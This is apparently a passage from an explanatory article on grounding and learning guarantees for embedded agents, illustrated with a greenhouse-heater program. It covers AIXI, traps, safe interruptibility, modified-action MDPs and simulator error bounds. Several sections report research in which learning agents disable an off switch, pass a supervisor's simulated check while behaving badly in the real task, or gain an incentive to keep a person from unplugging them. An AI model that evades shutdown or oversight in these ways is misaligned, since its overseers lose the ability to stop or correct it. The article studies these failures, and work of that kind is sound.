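An agent's success helps us choose between possible contents of a symbol only if the agent still succeeds when one content is true and the other false. Suppose the gardener tests two programs on cold mornings when the sun shines on the thermometer. If one keeps the plants warm, perhaps by using a second thermometer in the shade, its internal states must carry information about the air that the first thermometer's reading doesn't. The original program fails this test, so its earlier success gives no reason to think that HOT tracks the air rather than the reading.

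But on a function-based theory, HOT is about the air and is false on those mornings, so the failure doesn't show that HOT is about the reading. To settle what HOT is about, we need a standard of correctness as well as a record of behaviour, and the researchers supplied that standard in each case. Virgo and colleagues' observer chooses the good set, Richens and colleagues' questioner sets the goals, and Wang and colleagues knew where the knife was.

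## What does a learning guarantee say about the world behind the interface?

A learner that only tries to predict its percepts doesn't need anyone to set a standard for it, because it can check each prediction against the next percept. Researchers have proved strong results about such learners, each using a learning criterion, which is a formal standard of successful learning such as a limit on total prediction error. A greenhouse program that met such a criterion would predict the gateway's digits very well, but it might not know anything about the air.

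### A mixture of every computable environment

Solomonoff induction, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of symbols. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including hypotheses that involve chance, and gives simpler ones more weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the usual weight for a hypothesis ν:

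w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. A 10-bit hypothesis gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The method predicts with a weighted sum, or mixture, of all the hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

In this formula, ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to the sequence x. As the symbols arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them best.

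Since no term in the sum is negative, the sum is at least as large as any one term. So ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x) for every sequence x, a property called dominance. If we measure a predictor's loss as log₂(1/probability), so that it loses 1 bit when it gave probability 1/2 to what happened and 2 bits when it gave 1/4, dominance implies

loss of ξ ≤ loss of ν + K(ν)

Suppose the gateway's digits follow a deterministic rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down. Anyone who knew the rule would lose nothing, so the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence becomes. No real program can carry out the method exactly, because the mixture is incomputable.

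Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to agents. Each hypothesis is an environment that assigns probabilities to the agent's percepts given its actions. Each percept includes a reward, and AIXI chooses the actions that maximise its expected future reward under the mixture.

The prediction guarantee also holds in AIXI's setting, but it covers only the results of actions the agent takes, not what other actions would have led to. For any fixed policy, if the mixture gives the true environment positive weight, its predictions of what will happen under that policy converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. An action here is the command the agent issues, even if a controller overrides it before it reaches the heater.

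For example, suppose a learning version of the greenhouse program can earn a reward of 0.5 an hour by always sending OFF. It considers two hypotheses about the heater:

- With probability 0.6, the first ON command blows a fuse, and the reward is 0 for ever after.
- With probability 0.4, the heater works, and the program can earn 1 an hour by using it.

Sending ON has an expected reward of 0.4 an hour, so the program always sends OFF. As long as it does, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The heater may work, but the program will never receive evidence that it does. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. The program still meets the learning criterion, since it predicts every percept it receives.

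### Hypotheses that no percept can separate

One ON command would settle the question about the fuse, but for some pairs of hypotheses no command would help. This is the case when two environments ν₁ and ν₂ are observationally equivalent, or in symbols:

ν₁(p | h, a) = ν₂(p | h, a) for every history h, action a and percept p

Suppose a company runs nine copies of the program in real greenhouses and one against a perfect simulator. If we know nothing else about a particular copy, the odds that it is in a greenhouse are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule tells us how to update them:

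new odds = old odds × (probability of the percepts in the greenhouse ÷ their probability in the simulator)

With a perfect simulator, the ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 no matter how many digits the agent sees.

Now suppose the simulator tends to warm the air too quickly. One night the program sends ON, and the digit changes from 0 to 1 within a minute. The probability of this is 0.02 in a greenhouse and 0.4 in the simulator. The odds of a greenhouse against the simulator become 9 × 0.02 to 1 × 0.4, or 0.18 to 0.4, so the probability that the program is connected to the simulator is 0.4/0.58, about 0.69.

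| Evidence | Probability in the greenhouse | Probability in the simulator | Probability that the copy is in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.10 |
| Any history, perfect simulator | the same | the same | 0.10 |
| Fast warming, imperfect simulator | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| No fast warming, imperfect simulator | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

If the program repeats the test and the digit never changes too quickly, the program can become almost certain that it isn't in this imperfect simulator, but it can't rule out a perfect one.

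If a symbol's content depends on causes or purposes, HOT could be about the air in the nine greenhouse copies and about a stored number in the tenth. All ten learn equally well by the criterion, so meeting it isn't enough to make HOT about the air. AIXI defines an environment by the probabilities of percepts, so a greenhouse and a perfect simulator of it are the same environment and not separate hypotheses. The odds of 9 to 1 came from our knowledge of how many copies the company runs.

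The effect on decisions depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is only to maximize the reward in its percepts, every policy has the same expected reward in the greenhouse as in the perfect simulator, so knowing which one it is in wouldn't improve its choice of policy.

If the program's goal is to protect plants, it does need to know whether the greenhouse is real. Suppose it can also ring an alarm in the gardener's house, and that the alarm is real even when the greenhouse is simulated. Ringing it on a freezing night deprives the gardener of sleep worth 1 unit and saves plants worth 3 units, if there are any plants. At odds of 9 to 1 that the greenhouse is real, the expected gain is 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, so the program should ring the alarm. After the suspicious test result, the expected gain is 0.31 × 3 − 1, or about −0.07, so it should not. The copy in the perfect simulator never gets such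 a result, so it wakes the gardener on every simulated freezing night, even though there are no plants to save.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner's convergence to the true probabilities depends on realizability, the assumption that its prior gives the true environment positive probability. *Embedded World-Models*, which Demski and Garrabrant wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains what can still be guaranteed without that assumption. We can treat the hypotheses as experts and their weights as the learner's trust in them. The loss bound compares the learner's loss with each expert's, and its derivation doesn't assume that any expert is right.

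A learner with a bounded loss can still have very bad beliefs. Suppose a broken gateway sends 1s and 0s at random, like a fair coin, and the program gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that each digit is a 1 with probability 0.7 and that each digit is a 1 with probability 0.3. Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by 7/3. The program is therefore over 99% sure of the first hypothesis once there have been six more 1s than 0s, and over 99% sure of the second once there have been six more 0s than 1s. A fair coin produces both situations again and again, so the program swings between near-certainties for ever. When it is nearly sure of the first hypothesis, it expects a 1 with a probability of about 0.7, though the true probability is always 0.5. Yet its total loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than 1 bit.

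MIRI lists other possible failures, including bad estimates of averages, causal structure and latent variables, which are quantities that appear in a hypothesis but that the agent doesn't observe. Bad estimates of latent variables matter most for grounding, because the air temperature is a latent variable for a program that receives only digits. A hypothesis can predict the digits well and still be badly wrong about the air temperature.

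The known results about AIXI's actions also depend on realizability. If the environment is a random draw from AIXI's prior, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward, but this is little more than its definition. The other result is for a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling: it picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any environment that a computer with access to random numbers could produce, this agent's policy approaches the best one in the long run.

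The mixture includes every computable environment, but it may still leave out the true one. An embedded agent's environment may contain other agents as powerful as itself, and AIXI's own behaviour isn't computable, so an environment with a second AIXI in it is missing from the first one's hypotheses. MIRI's more basic objection is that AIXI has to be far larger than the world it learns about, which no embedded agent can be.

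### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Even with a realizable prior, an agent can learn the truth too late. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its true environment. An agent counts as having learned its environment if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that traps make such learning impossible in general. A trap is a state in which the agent is bound to keep losing reward at a steady rate.

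Her example has two actions and two possible environments. In the first environment, action a earns a reward of 1 each time, while action b traps the agent forever in a state with no reward. In the second, the effects of the actions are swapped. In greenhouse terms, one of two unlabelled commands runs the heater, and the other opens a roof vent that jams open in the frost and kills the plants.

Suppose the agent takes action a on its first step with probability q. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least (1 − q)T in the first environment and at least qT in the second. At least one of these bounds is T/2 or more, so no algorithm does well in both environments.

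The agent predicts well here. If it starts with equal weights, the result of its first command tells it which environment it is in, and it loses only 1 bit in total. By the time it learns what it should have done, however, the plants are dead. The long-run result for Thompson sampling does not protect the plants either. Meulemans and colleagues note that every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect the world, so an agent whose vent has jammed open meets the standard whatever it does.

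Kosoy describes two common ways around the problem. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or ignore the lasting effects of earlier mistakes. She points out that algorithms with good regret bounds for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

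Her own solution allows the agent to hand some decisions to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent works as follows:

1. It samples a hypothesis about the environment and the advisor, and works out the best action if that hypothesis is true.
2. It checks whether the advisor might take this action, according to every hypothesis that it hasn't yet discarded as too improbable.
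3. If so, the action is probably safe, and the agent takes it. If not, the advisor acts, and the agent learns from the result.

Kosoy proves that regret then grows more slowly than the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps it cares about. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows by a factor of about 1,000, and the number of decisions the agent hands over by a factor of about 10. The proof covers a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

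This helps with the doubtful fuse too. The program couldn't safely find out whether ON was dangerous, but the gardener may already know. The guarantee depends on knowledge that the advisor acquired separately, and on the agent being right that the advisor is safe.

### Predicting your own actions

All of these guarantees treat the agent's actions as inputs from outside the environment. But the greenhouse program runs on a physical computer, so the same physical laws produce its percepts and its commands. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study perhaps the most direct way to account for this. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's mixture to the sequence of actions and percepts, a₁, p₁, a₂, p₂, …, so each hypothesis has to predict both.

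Joint AIXI therefore learns from its own actions. When it takes an action, the hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, which can change what it expects the next percept to be. But no hypothesis in the mixture can fully describe how joint AIXI chooses its actions, because its planning is harder to compute than anything in the mixture. Realizability fails, so Wyeth and Hutter assume nothing about the actions and treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

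They test it on what may be the simplest possible environment, which copies each action back as the next percept. A gateway might do this if, instead of the temperature, it reported the last command as 1 for ON and 0 for OFF. Most people would spot the pattern almost at once.

Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn the copying environment. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the mixture gives to the correct copy keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, however long the pattern has held. Its probability for the whole run of correct percepts therefore shrinks to 0. AIXI's ordinary mixture never gives that run a probability below the weight of the copying environment, which would be about one in a million if the environment took 20 bits to describe. The joint mixture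 therefore doesn't dominate the ordinary one, and the proof of bounded loss no longer applies.

The failure involves missing probability. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Suppose that after an ON command the mixture gives 0.6 to a 1, 0.0006 to a 0, and the rest to neither. The usual repair, Solomonoff normalisation, divides each probability by their sum, which raises the probability of a 1 to 0.999.

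With normalisation, Wyeth and Hutter recover a positive result. If the environment is deterministic and computable, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled this. The result also doesn't establish how quickly the agent learns.

The negative result shows that the standard guarantee doesn't transfer to this kind of embedded agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would behave badly. The troublesome action sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that joint AIXI may never choose one. It might learn perfectly well from the actions it does choose.

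### Agents that belong to their own hypothesis class

The adversary was needed only because joint AIXI's behaviour lay outside its own hypotheses. Enlarging the set of hypotheses to include the agent may not fix this, because a larger set changes what the agent believes, and so what it does, and the new behaviour may again be missing. Game theorists call a version of this the grain of truth problem. They want a large set of strategies that also contains a best strategy for any player who is uncertain which of them the others are using. Players can't solve this by simulating each other, because each simulation would have to contain another and none would ever finish.

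Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with this. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", and M may consult the same oracle.

The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some self-referential questions at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the machine would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal chances, the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, and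 the rules allow either answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold p.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with the oracle can produce. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that such a machine can compute the best policy for an agent with these hypotheses. The hypotheses therefore include environments containing other equally powerful agents.

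In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) correct and extend this work. They prove that agents who use Thompson sampling, and who know neither the game nor the other players' strategies, come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can compute better and better approximations to them, but generally can't compute how close each approximation is.

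In Meulemans and colleagues' framework, embedded universal predictive intelligence, each hypothesis is a universe, a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI. Unlike in joint AIXI, the hypotheses include universes that contain the agent itself, so the agent's predictions of its own actions and its percepts both converge to the true probabilities.

An embedded agent can learn about the rest of the world from its own choices. Suppose two greenhouses share a fuse that blows if both heaters are on, and the same program runs in both with the same digits. An embedded agent can reason that if it sends ON, the other copy probably will too, whereas a program that treats its command as an outside input may see no connection between the two choices. Meulemans and colleagues use the example of a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Both players do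 better if both cooperate than if both defect, though each would gain by defecting alone. The embedded agent cooperates because its choice is evidence of what its copy will do.

The same reasoning can make dogmatic beliefs worse. The agent may treat deviating from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, and so never deviate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. Their agents reach only a subjective equilibrium, in which each policy is close to optimal according to the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

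There are two ways to build the framework. One uses reflective oracles, which allow agents to have different priors and to plan over an infinite future, but the oracle can assign arbitrary output probabilities to a machine that never finishes. The other uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions and excludes such machines. However, every agent then has to use the same prior and can consult the oracle only a limited number of times before each action, so it can only approximate the best plan.

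| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The environment is computable, and the actions come from outside it | Accurate predictions of percepts under the policy that the agent follows |
| Joint AIXI with normalisation | The environment is computable and deterministic | Accurate predictions of percepts in the long run, whatever the actions |
| Reflective oracles with Thompson sampling | The game is computable, and the players' strategies need at most a shared oracle | Approximate Nash equilibrium, even in an unknown game |
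| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | One program with a shared oracle produces both actions and percepts | Accurate predictions of percepts and of the agent's own actions, and a policy close to the best by its own beliefs |

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency, partly because approximations to them exist. MIRI emphasizes the drawbacks more, since the agents still need unlimited computing power and have to know every consequence of their beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues accept that any practical version of their own agents would probably lose the grain of truth. They also point out that their agents predict each other consistently because they all use one oracle whose answers were consistent from the start, a common source that real agents don't have.

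These agents are embedded in the sense that their hypotheses cover their own actions. But a hypothesis still doesn't have to specify which physical computer the agent is, or how the agent's percepts relate to that computer's states, as a bridge hypothesis would. Meulemans and colleagues also add the weights of all programs that give the same probabilities to histories, and count those programs as a single universe. The greenhouse and its perfect simulator therefore remain one hypothesis, even for an agent that predicts itself correctly.

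## What changes when a controller alters the actions or a simulator supplies the readings?

A learning guarantee covers everything beyond the agent's interface, including any machinery that changes its commands or generates its percepts. Designers don't always want the agent to learn about that machinery. A gardener might want the greenhouse program to allow for a weak heater but ignore the times she overrides its commands by hand. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of how it keeps records.

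### Crediting the act or the command

Suppose the program can now send three commands. HEAT runs the heater at full power for an hour and earns a reward of 1, WAIT leaves it on a low setting and earns 0.4, and OFF shuts it down and earns 0. The program starts without these values and estimates them by averaging the rewards it receives. A limiter in the gateway protects the wiring by replacing HEAT with OFF 70% of the time. The gateway also reports which action it executed.

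So about three of every ten HEAT commands earn a reward of 1, and the other seven earn 0. One version of the program, the act learner, credits each reward to the action the gateway executed, so it records the three 1s under HEAT and the seven 0s under OFF. Another version, the command learner, records all ten rewards under HEAT because that is the command it sent.

| | Value of HEAT | Value of WAIT | Command it settles on | Reward per hour |
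|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act learner | 1 | 0.4 | HEAT | 0.3 |
| Command learner | 0.3 | 0.4 | WAIT | 0.4 |

The act learner keeps commanding HEAT, although it would earn more by waiting. If the limiter blocked less than 60% of HEAT commands, both learners would command HEAT, because doing so would earn more than 0.4 on average. If an electrician removes the limiter, the act learner's values are already correct, while the command learner keeps waiting until it has tried HEAT often enough to raise the command's average reward.

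Both averages are correct. An hour of heating earns 1, and an hour after sending HEAT earns 0.3 on average. HEAT stands for an executed act in the act learner and for a command in the command learner. On Demski's view, a symbol means what something has optimised it to reflect. Here the update rule does the optimising. It fits the act learner's value to what heating earns and the command learner's value to what sending HEAT earns. The act learner does badly because it chooses between commands using a value that is about acts.

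The act learner also depends on the gateway's reports. Suppose a fault makes the gateway report HEAT whenever the program commands HEAT, even if the limiter has switched the heater off. The act learner then lowers its value for HEAT towards 0.3 and starts to wait, just like the command learner, though nobody has changed its code. If the value is still about executed heating, it is now wrong.

### What common algorithms converge to

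Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one more element, P(a | π, s), which is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. For the limiter,

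P(HEAT | π, s) = 0.3 π(HEAT | s)

P(OFF | π, s) = π(OFF | s) + 0.7 π(HEAT | s)

The same element can describe a damaged motor, a human override, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. When a takes effect in s, earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little towards a target. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Langlois and Everitt compare three targets:

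- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the next actions a′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the same formula, but a′ is the action that actually takes effect next.

Without a controller, all three algorithms lead to the best policy. With a controller, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values for the environment without it, so they behave as if every command will take effect. The proof requires every action to take effect infinitely often in every state, so it wouldn't cover a limiter that always blocked HEAT.

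Empirical Sarsa accounts for what the controller will do to later actions, but not to the one it is choosing now. In some environments it has no stable solution to converge to. A fourth method, evolution strategies, tries many variants of the whole policy, without keeping a table of action values, and favours those that receive the most reward. It therefore adapts to the controller in any way that increases reward.

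Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms on two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions replace 90% of its choices.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
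|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

We want an agent to leave both the switch and the whisky alone, but none of the four algorithms does both. They treat being stopped and being drunk as the same sort of event, in which the action that takes effect differs from the one chosen. A designer can fix this by having the agent record the actions it chose while drunk, as the command learner does. Q-learning then treats the whisky's effects as part of the world and avoids the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the controller's changes depend on what the policy does in the current state and not on the rest of the policy.

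Such differences come from which next action an algorithm uses in its update target. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed them to whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning.

In a third experiment, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it act. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not adapt to this check, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the check and badly in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that the algorithms that earned less reward may be preferable here, because their bad behaviour stays visible. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that good behaviour in a simulated test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the real task, even when the simulation's physics is accurate.

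### Safe interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies the case in which the controller is a person with a stop button. In its example, a warehouse robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, though nobody intended this.

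They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy. If h is the history so far, the interrupted agent follows

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here I(h) indicates whether to interrupt, π_INT is the policy the agent follows when interrupted, and θₜ caps the probability of an interruption at step t. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the formula is one choice of P(a | π, s).

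A policy π is safely interruptible if its value approaches that of the best policy for the uninterrupted task, even though interruptions affected the history it learned from. Both values are calculated as if there will be no more interruptions. The cap θₜ on the probability of interruption has to rise to 1 so that interruptions eventually become reliable, but it has to rise slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

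Maximising the reward actually received can violate this condition. In one of their proofs, γ is 0.5 and the agent chooses between two routines:

- It can earn 0.9 on every step without interruption, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 in total.
- It can earn 1 on every step, which is worth 2, but by a route on which an operator can force it to take an action that earns 0.

If the operator does this at least half the time, the second routine is worth at most 1.75. The agent that maximises its actual reward therefore chooses 0.9 a step and is never interrupted again. A safely interruptible agent would learn to prefer the routine worth 2.

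Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Its target uses the value of the best next action, regardless of which action is executed, so interruptions change how often it tries each action but not the values it converges to. Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, isn't safely interruptible, but it becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the uninterrupted policy.

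These proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, which rules out Kosoy's traps. Orseau and Armstrong also give a safely interruptible agent for all deterministic computable environments. They didn't base it on AIXI, because AIXI may not explore enough to approach the best policy.

The effect of an intervention depends on which action the gateway reports to the agent. Suppose the gardener overrides HEAT at the gateway, and the gateway reports OFF. Q-learning then assigns the lost reward to OFF and keeps its high value for HEAT. If she unplugs the heater instead, the gateway reports HEAT and the reward is 0. The program will learn that heating sometimes fails, and it has a reason to keep her away from the plug if it can find a way. The two interventions are nearly the same, but only the first counts as an interruption in the theorem.

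### How far can a simulator's errors spread?

A simulator replaces everything beyond the interface, so the agent's rewards and percepts no longer come from the greenhouse at all. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much this can matter. It assumes that

- rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in the simulator and the world, and
- for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, which means that no event's probability differs by more than ε.

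If V(π) is the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect, then

|V(π) in the world − V(π) in the simulator| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

At worst, a wrong transition loses the agent all its later reward, whose discounted total is at most γ/(1 − γ). A wrong transition occurs with probability at most ε on each step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying these three quantities gives the bound.

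*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that this bound counts some losses twice, since an agent that has already lost all its future reward can't lose it again. The paper derives the smallest bound that always holds. The table shows both bounds for ε = 0.01.

| γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
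| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

An error of one percentage point is therefore minor for an agent planning about ten steps ahead but serious for one planning a hundred steps ahead. The original bound in the last row is larger than any possible value, so it is uninformative.

The improved bound is still large because some small errors have large effects. Suppose the simulated heater never breaks, while the real one has a 1% chance each hour of failing for good. The program gets a reward of 1 each hour while the heater works and 0 afterwards. At γ = 0.99, its policy is worth 100 in the simulator and about 50.3 in the greenhouse, a difference of 49.7. This is essentially the example Lobel and Parr use to show that their bound can't be improved.

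### Low regret in the wrong system

Regret in a simulator compares the agent with the best policy for the simulator. An agent may have no regret there and a lot in the greenhouse, because the simulator can overrate the agent's policy and underrate a better one. If B is a bound on the error in each policy's value, then

regret in the world ≤ regret in the simulator + 2B

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, 2B is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so even a perfect score in the simulator guarantees almost nothing.

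The actual loss is often much smaller than this, but training tends to make it larger. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that engineers usually fit a simulator to be accurate on average, while a learning algorithm searches for whatever scores well, even if the score depends on the simulator's mistakes.

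For example, a greenhouse simulator might wrongly predict that switching the heater on and off every minute warms the air without using fuel. If the engineer's records contain rapid switching on only 1 step in 1,000, the simulator could be right about the other 99.9% and appear very accurate. But a program that is rewarded for warmth and penalized for fuel use will learn to switch the heater rapidly all the time, so it will always be in the situation that the simulator gets wrong. This is consistent with the lemma, because ε has to cover the worst state and action, not the average one.

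Dann and colleagues also reject a simulator that matches only the value of the best policy. The greenhouse and the simulator could both have a highest possible value of 80 but require quite different policies to reach it. Dann and colleagues propose a game in which one player looks for the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and the world, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. In their experiments, this method cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most to the policies. The game needs data from the world because nobody can measure the difference using the simulator alone.

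By this standard, a simulator can be perfect for earning reward without being observationally equivalent to the world. For example, if a television in the corner of the room is showing static, a simulator that omits the static predicts the percepts badly but can still give every policy its correct value.

### Measuring the robot or varying the simulator

Robotics engineers have two common remedies for a simulator's errors, and they often use them together.

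System identification fits the simulator to measurements. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a project on robot hands, drove each joint with smoothly oscillating commands and recorded how it moved. It then replayed the same commands in simulation and adjusted each joint's simulated stiffness and damping until the movements matched. In the greenhouse, an engineer could switch the heater on and off on a schedule and adjust the simulator's rate of heat loss until its temperatures matched the logged ones.

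Domain randomisation trains the agent in many simulators that differ from one another, in the hope that the policy will also work in the real world. *FADA* (2026), on humanoid robots, lists mass, friction, motor response, delays and sensor noise among the things that engineers vary. But one policy then has to suit all these cases. According to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), the result is an average solution that doesn't fit the particular robot.

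Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two remedies on a simulated pendulum. A second simulated pendulum, with hidden settings, stood in for the real one. Its mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. They varied the number of test runs used to estimate the mass and length, and the width of the range around that estimate from which training values were drawn. They trained ten policies for each of 25 combinations and scored them on the second pendulum. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

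| Training simulator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Initial guess, no measurement | −771 |
| No measurement, randomised over the full plausible range | −749 |
| Estimate from 5 runs | about −420 |
| Estimate from 10 runs | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 runs | −337 |

Ten runs closed most of the gap. The policies trained over the full range did barely better than those trained on the wrong guess, even though that range included the true mass and length. Once any measurements were available, randomising widely around the estimate worsened the score by roughly 165 to 198 points.

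After 50 runs, the estimates of mass and length were still well off. Their combined distance from the true values had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64, partly because of sensor noise. A number that an engineer labels "mass" can therefore help train a useful policy without being an accurate estimate of the mass. This makes successful transfer weak evidence that the simulator's variables match the quantities they are named after.

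The experiment favoured measurement because the right values of mass and length would have made the training simulator exactly correct. In practice, simulators leave out things such as delays or play in the gears, and no choice of mass and length can add them. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful in those cases. Even in their own tests, it helped when they had no measurements and the initial guess was far enough from the true values.

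*AGILE* (2026), which presents a system for training humanoid robots, reports transferring five tasks from simulation to real robots, including standing up and dancing. During development, the main failures came from errors in modelling the motors and the robot's contact with its surroundings, and from policies that demanded movements the motors couldn't follow. Randomisation and penalties on extreme movements dealt with both problems. The team had no external motion-capture system, so they judged success on the real robots by watching them and couldn't measure how closely the robots followed their targets.

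In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt a two-legged robot to conditions that its original simulator never covered. They first train a policy in simulation, along with a neural network that predicts how the robot will move. They then run several versions of the policy on the real robot, retrain the network on the results, and use it as a new simulator in which to improve the policy. They use several versions because data from a single policy covers few situations, and the network makes plausible but wrong predictions about the rest. They report that the robot adapted to a load of up to 80% of its own weight and to an oiled floor. The method still relies on the robot's own sensors, so a constant sensor error would carry over into the new simulator.

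### Which system does each criterion measure?

Engineers can draw the agent's boundary in different places without changing what the criterion measures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study safety filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last stage of the agent's policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both cases, since the filter stays in the system either way.

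The choice can still affect learning. If a filter caps the heater at 60% power, commands for 70% and 100% have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from them that 70% was closer to the limit. Markgraf and colleagues found that this problem usually does more harm when the filter is inside the policy, though penalizing the agent according to the size of each correction helps.

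By contrast, Q-learning that credits executed actions learns values that do not account for the controller. The table extends this comparison to the other criteria.

| Criterion | System it measures |
|---|---|
| Error in predicting percepts | the environment together with everything between it and the agent |
| Regret, based on commands sent and rewards received | the environment together with its controller |
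| Convergence of Q-learning that credits commands | the environment together with its controller |
| Convergence of Q-learning that credits executed actions | the bare environment |
| Safe interruptibility | the bare environment, starting from histories that include interruptions |
| Regret during training in a simulator | the simulator |
| Fit in system identification | the simulator, compared with what the real sensors report |
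| Reward after deployment | the physical environment together with its real sensors, motors and filters |

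## Can an agent succeed through an intermediary whose language it does not know?

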